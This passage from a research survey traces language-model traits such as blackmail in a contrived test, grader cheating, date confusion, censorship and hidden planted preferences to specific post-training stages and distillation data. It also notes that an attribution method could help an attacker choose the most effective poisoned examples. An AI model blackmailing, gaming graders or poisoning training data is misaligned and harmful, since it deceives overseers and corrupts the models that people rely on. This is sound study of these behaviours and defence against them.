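The effect of the agents is the hardest to separate. Minder and colleagues gave GPT-5 the token lists and the steered answers at the start, whereas AuditBench's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to call its tool, sort through the output and decide what to ask next. The tool-to-agent gap shows that some of the shortfall came from the agent, not the evidence. But a weaker version of GPT-5 still named most topics in the earlier study. Rerunning AuditBench with a stronger agent, and with activation differences among its tools, would show how much each contributes.

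The two studies also defined success differently. For the model that is sceptical of regulation, Minder and colleagues would have given "AI policy" a grade of 2, but in AuditBench the agent had to identify the scepticism, although it had ten guesses. The earlier scoring therefore favoured token lists. Neither score measures how the tools would perform on a behaviour that nobody implanted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) considers it unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

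## Tracing a change to a training stage and to training data

Comparing an ordinary chat model with its pretrained version shows only that a behaviour arose somewhere in post-training, which may have had several stages and hundreds of thousands of examples.

Saved checkpoints help narrow down when in training a change arose. *Where Do LLM Values Come From*, for example, tracks how the values of Olmo, a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, change over post-training. But checkpoints can't show what a later stage would have done if an earlier one had been different. Finding that out requires retraining the model with the suspected part of the training removed or replaced.

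### Separating two stages

Suppose a model flatters its users in 1% of its answers after pretraining, 10% after supervised fine-tuning and 30% after reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning examples seem to have introduced the flattery and reinforcement learning to have strengthened it, which it could have done in two ways. It may have tripled whatever rate it started from, since it can reward flattery only when the model produces some. Or its tasks may reward flattery so strongly that they add 20 percentage points to almost any starting rate. The table shows what each explanation predicts if we replace the suspected examples, the suspected tasks or both.

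| Fine-tuning examples | Reinforcement learning tasks | Final rate if the tasks triple it | Final rate if the tasks add 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 30% | 30% |
| Original | Replaced | 10% | 10% |
| Replaced | Original | 3% | 21% |
| Replaced | Replaced | 1% | 1% |

Replacing only the tasks confirms that they contribute, but the result is 10% under both explanations. To tell the explanations apart, we have to replace the fine-tuning examples and keep the original tasks. If the result is 3%, cleaning up the fine-tuning data would nearly solve the problem. If it is 21%, the developers would have to change the tasks too. Real results could easily fall in between, and we would need to repeat each run with different random seeds. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common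 during reinforcement learning.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares two versions each of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. One is the pretrained model with only Gemini's supervised fine-tuning added, and the other is the production model, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team measured how often the models chose badly in ethical dilemmas, noticed that they were being tested, refused harmless requests, answered harmful ones or cheated on a programming task. It also had language models rate the answers to 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The two versions scored very similarly on every measure.

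This behavioural evidence from training runs shows that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are enough to give Gemini most of these traits. It doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could produce the same traits from a different starting point, which is the question in the third row of the table. The team also warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may change in future versions of Gemini.

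The traits may not originate in supervised fine-tuning either. Its example answers often come from another model, the teacher, and training a student model on them is called distillation. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that favoured gambles and sometimes made up reasons why a rule against them didn't apply. Students from three model families picked up this kind of reasoning from supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Training could pass on the habit even with dilemmas that allowed either choice, where no answer broke a rule. A trait that reinforcement learning created in a teacher could therefore reach a student that never went through reinforcement learning.

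### Exchanging answers between Gemini and Olmo

The team's next post, Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026), looks for the part of supervised fine-tuning that causes three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model expresses negative emotion when users keep telling it that it is wrong. When it summarises documents from 2026, it sometimes doubts that the year is 2026. It also resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Olmo 3 doesn't have these traits after its own supervised fine-tuning, although it probably avoids blackmail only because it isn't capable enough to notice the opportunity.

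The researchers trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo's training data, changing only the answers. One set was Olmo's original training answers, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote another. Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini's answers but not with Olmo's original training answers. With answers from two other teacher models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, the student's scores roughly followed the teacher's.

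Since the prompts and the starting model were the same each time, the answers must have caused the difference. The model trained on Olmo's answers rarely took the opportunity for blackmail, but it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the others, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the result. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell as soon as the model trained on Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher hardly affected it. The cause may be the prompts in Gemini's own training data or the answers to those prompts, but the experiment doesn't show which.

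The researchers then exchanged the answers to only some of the prompts. For date confusion, they chose the 734 prompts on which either answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they chose 540 on which either answer involved playing a role. The result was the same for both traits:

| Chosen prompts | All other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
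| Dropped | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Dropped | Olmo's answers | Absent |

Gemini's answers to 5–7% of the prompts were enough to produce the trait, and replacing those answers removed it, but dropping the same prompts had almost no effect. The first two rows suggest that these answers cause the trait, while the third shows that the model acquires it even without them.

Both conclusions are right because they answer different questions. After removing Gemini's answers about dates, its other answers still lead the student towards the trait. Replacing them with Olmo's answers shows the student what to do instead. The claim that these examples caused the behaviour is therefore incomplete until we say what would have replaced them. Google DeepMind compares the method to activation patching, where researchers usually replace an activation with one from another prompt instead of setting it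 to zero.

Blackmail also transferred much more easily than date confusion. Of the five groups of prompts the researchers tried, only the one with dates affected date confusion more than its size would predict, whereas almost all of them affected blackmail. Using Gemini's answers on only 89 prompts, ones where one of the models had refused a request, increased blackmail.

### Why removing visible examples often fails

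Deleting the training examples that show a trait does not always prevent a model from learning it. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (Conmy, 2026) tested this kind of filtering with public models from different families. For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was a pretrained Qwen model. A language model deleted 1,011 of the 20,000 training answers because they contained at least a trace of negative emotion. The student still scored 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 10, higher than a control that had learned from Llama. Deleting every answer flagged by any of several judging passes removed almost twice as many answers but lowered the score only to 0.63, a difference within the variation between runs.

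In the blackmail experiment, the student was a chat model from Nvidia. It blackmailed in about 5% of trials before the training and 26% afterwards. Deleting the 844 prompts related to roleplay left the rate at 26.2%, but replacing the answers to those prompts with ones from a model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 8.7%. This agrees well with the Gemini result, which came from different models.

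In the test of political censorship, a Qwen teacher that often denies facts about subjects such as Tiananmen answered the same 20,000 general prompts. A classifier found only four answers that touched on sensitive Chinese topics, so there was almost nothing to filter out. After training on the rest, a small Llama model denied about 35% of the facts in the test, up from 1%. Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the training data. The rate fell to about 5% with honest answers from Gemma and rose to 48% with answers from Qwen.

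There are several possible reasons why a trait survives filtering:

- Some of the remaining examples show it too mildly for the filter to notice.
- The student infers from the rest of the answers what sort of assistant would write them, and adopts the trait as part of that character.
- The remaining data don't cover the situation in which the trait appears, so the student falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
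- Subliminal learning passes the trait on through patterns unrelated to it.

The last explanation is unlikely here, because subliminal learning rarely works unless the teacher and student started from the same model, and in these experiments they didn't. A simple version of the second explanation also failed a test. When Conmy removed every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed as much distress as before. The student might still infer a character without giving it a name. Nobody has yet identified which examples or properties of the data transmit these traits despite the filtering.

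Students don't inherit everything from their teachers. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on finance answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which heavily censors its answers to China-sensitive questions. The students became better at financial reasoning and were no more censored than before. The study comes from a company that offers such models. Its result doesn't contradict Conmy's, because a narrow set of finance questions may reveal much less of the teacher's character than 20,000 general prompts.

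Filtering also assumes that an example has the same effect whatever other data it is mixed with. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating in response to a prompt whose only instruction was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before the training. When they added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, until cheating made up only 20% of the data, the rate under the cheating prompt rose to 16%. They attribute the rise to the clean examples teaching the model to associate the misbehaviour with that prompt. A test of the cheating examples alone would therefore have made them look nearly harmless.

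### Tracing harmful answers to preference examples

The exchange experiments begin with a guess about which examples matter, such as those with dates. Attribution methods instead score every example, and researchers can then test the highest-scoring ones by retraining.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a change in OLMo 2 7B, for which Ai2 has published the checkpoints before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint refuses to write false claims about a competitor, but the later one often complies if the request also contains a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Comparing the checkpoints therefore identifies preference training as the stage that introduced the change. The remaining task is to find the responsible examples among 378,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

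The method describes both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a vector. It runs all the texts through the earlier checkpoint and averages the activations over each answer:

b = average over test prompts of [h(later checkpoint's answer) − h(earlier checkpoint's answer)]

d = h(preferred answer) − h(rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity of b and d. It is high if the preferred answer differs from the rejected one in the same way as the later checkpoint's answers differ from the earlier one's. Only one model computes the activations, so b represents a difference between texts, unlike the activation differences in earlier sections. In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt was harmful or explicit, the preferred answer complied, and the rejected one refused.

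Goodfire tested the ranking by repeating the preference training from the earlier checkpoint:

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote answers | 84% |

The first row is the best evidence that these pairs contributed to the behaviour, because removing them doesn't add a new training signal. Swapping the labels trains the model to refuse, so the larger reduction may partly come from that new training. Removing four models' answers also removes everything else those models contributed.

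The activation method did better than two alternatives when the researchers removed many pairs, but not when they removed the fewest. One alternative used a language model to rate how toxic each answer was, and the other compared gradients, as explained later in this section. Excluding retraining, scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations once the vector b existed, compared with about $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model.

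### Predicting the effect of a dataset

Developers would rather find such problems before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Ai2's supervised data, trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, and recorded which features were active in each preferred and rejected answer.

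A feature scores +1 if it is active only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected answer, and 0 otherwise. The researchers average these scores over groups of related features and compare one part of the dataset with the rest. Suppose a refusal feature scores −1, −1, 0 and −1 on four prompts that present a crime as fiction, and averages +0.05 elsewhere. The difference is −0.75 − 0.05 = −0.80, so we would expect training to make the model refuse such prompts less often.

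Across the dataset, the predictions closely matched the changes after training (R² = 0.9, where 1 is perfect). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 0.58, partly because each kind often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. The same autoencoder measured both the predicted and the actual changes, and the test prompts also came from Dolci, so the 0.9 doesn't measure how well the method predicts behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. But separate safety benchmarks confirmed one prediction, that preference training would make the model answer harmful requests more often.

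The method also found behaviours that few people would have thought to test for. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) describes a group of prompts for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. In the preference pairs for these prompts, the preferred answer contains the scene and the rejected one is a polite refusal. After training, the model complied enthusiastically with such requests. It also praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics, although its flattery in general had hardly changed. It added more links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all of these links were invented.

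Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the training with several possible fixes, on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The most consistent was reward shaping, which subtracts a penalty for the unwanted concept from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

Here s measures how strongly an answer shows the concept, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, an answer with a reward of 3 and s = 2 drops to a reward of 1, while an answer with a reward of 2 and s = 0 stays at 2, so the preference reverses. Ordinary preference training had made the models refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless. Reward shaping restored or increased the refusal of harmful requests, left the models less likely to refuse harmless ones, and kept much of the improvement in general abilities.

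A successful fix doesn't necessarily confirm the diagnosis. With a large enough λ, reward shaping can add more refusal than the data removed, so the fix could work even if the researchers had blamed the wrong examples. Removing the suspected examples and retraining is a more direct test of cause.

The fixes worked less well on behaviours limited to one kind of prompt. The best fix for each reduced, on average, the fan fiction, the physics flattery, the invented links and a tendency to recognise which benchmark a question came from, but only the reduction in links was statistically significant. Preference training still increased the fan fiction somewhat after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have introduced the behaviour, with other preference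 examples strengthening it later. Testing this would require repeating the supervised fine-tuning without that group, then applying the same preference training, as in the third row of the flattery table.

### Finding a planted trait with gradients

Gradients offer a more direct estimate of what an example does to a model. If ℓ is the model's loss on an example and B is a measure of the behaviour, a small training step of size η on that example changes B by about

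−η (∇B · ∇ℓ)

where each gradient ∇ lists how fast a quantity changes with every weight. In a model with two weights, let ∇B be (2, 1) and ∇ℓ be (−3, 1). Their dot product is −5, so a step of size 0.01 raises B by about 0.05. Influence functions, which Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes, also estimate the effect of individual documents. The team used them to look for the origins of Olmo's social reasoning.

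An estimate of this kind may hold only for one training run. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models to continue lists of random numbers and calculated how each number would shift a model's choice of favourite animal. Retraining the model while ignoring selected numbers changed the animal it named, which confirmed the estimates. However, the best numbers to ignore differed between models, and even between runs of the same recipe with different random seeds or data orders.

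In *GhostBusters*, Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) used gradients on data with a known hidden trait. The data came from a teacher model, Gemma 3 12B, which was instructed to like Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the United Kingdom and then answered ordinary prompts. Its answers no longer contained obvious references to the subject, but a student model trained on them still acquired the preference. For each of the 4,000 altered answers, the researchers also had a clean answer to the same prompt.

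The GradDiff method can be used without knowing the subject in advance. It produced the labels American politics, devotional language, Soviet history and British spelling, which correspond to the four subjects. A similar method based on activations produced labels less clearly related to the subjects. British spelling is something a filter for explicit references would miss, and it suggests that at least some of these "hidden" signals are visible in the text to someone who knows to look for them.

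The labels by themselves don't show which answers caused the preference. Rosser and colleagues tested that by retraining with selected answers replaced by their clean versions. Replacing 1% of them had very different effects depending on how the researchers chose that 1%:

| How the researchers chose the answers | How often the student mentioned the planted subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
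| At random | 61% |
| By a language model's judgement | 54% |
| By MAGIC, an existing attribution method | 37% |
| By SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

They also did the reverse, putting altered answers into a clean dataset. When SwapMagic chose which half to replace, the student mentioned the subject 66% of the time, slightly more than after training on the fully altered data. When the half was chosen at random, the student never mentioned it. A filter could therefore remove half of the bad examples and still miss the ones that matter, so the share removed can be a misleading measure of success. An attacker could also use SwapMagic to choose the most effective poisoned examples.

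Rosser and colleagues call their test unrealistically favourable. Real distillation data don't come with a clean version of every answer. However, a developer could create clean versions by giving the same prompts to another model, as Google DeepMind in effect did with Olmo's data. The teacher and student in the test were also the same model, which may make transfer easier.

### The cost of retraining

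Retraining provides the strongest evidence that particular data caused a behaviour, because it tests the counterfactual directly. Features, activations and gradients can suggest which examples to change, but scores based on them remain predictions until someone trains the model without those examples.

Tracing a change by retraining can be cheap on a small scale. In Conmy's experiment on negative emotion, generating the teacher's answers cost about $3 and one training run about $30, not counting the filtering. But the number of runs grows quickly. Google DeepMind did four runs for most of the prompt groups it tested, and each run must be repeated with several seeds to separate a real effect from chance. Repeating a leading model's entire post-training this often would cost far more, and Rosser and colleagues expect that even their attribution methods may be difficult to apply to such models.

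Access is often a bigger obstacle than money. Retraining requires the checkpoint from before the stage in question, the training data and the recipe, not just the model's final weights. Ai2 publishes all of these for Olmo, along with its tests of general ability, and Leon Bergen of Goodfire says this meant the researchers "didn't have to guess" which part of the pipeline had an effect. Only Google can run the equivalent experiment on Gemini. Outsiders can train an open model on a closed model's answers, which can show that those answers can pass on a trait, but not that the closed model acquired it in the same way.
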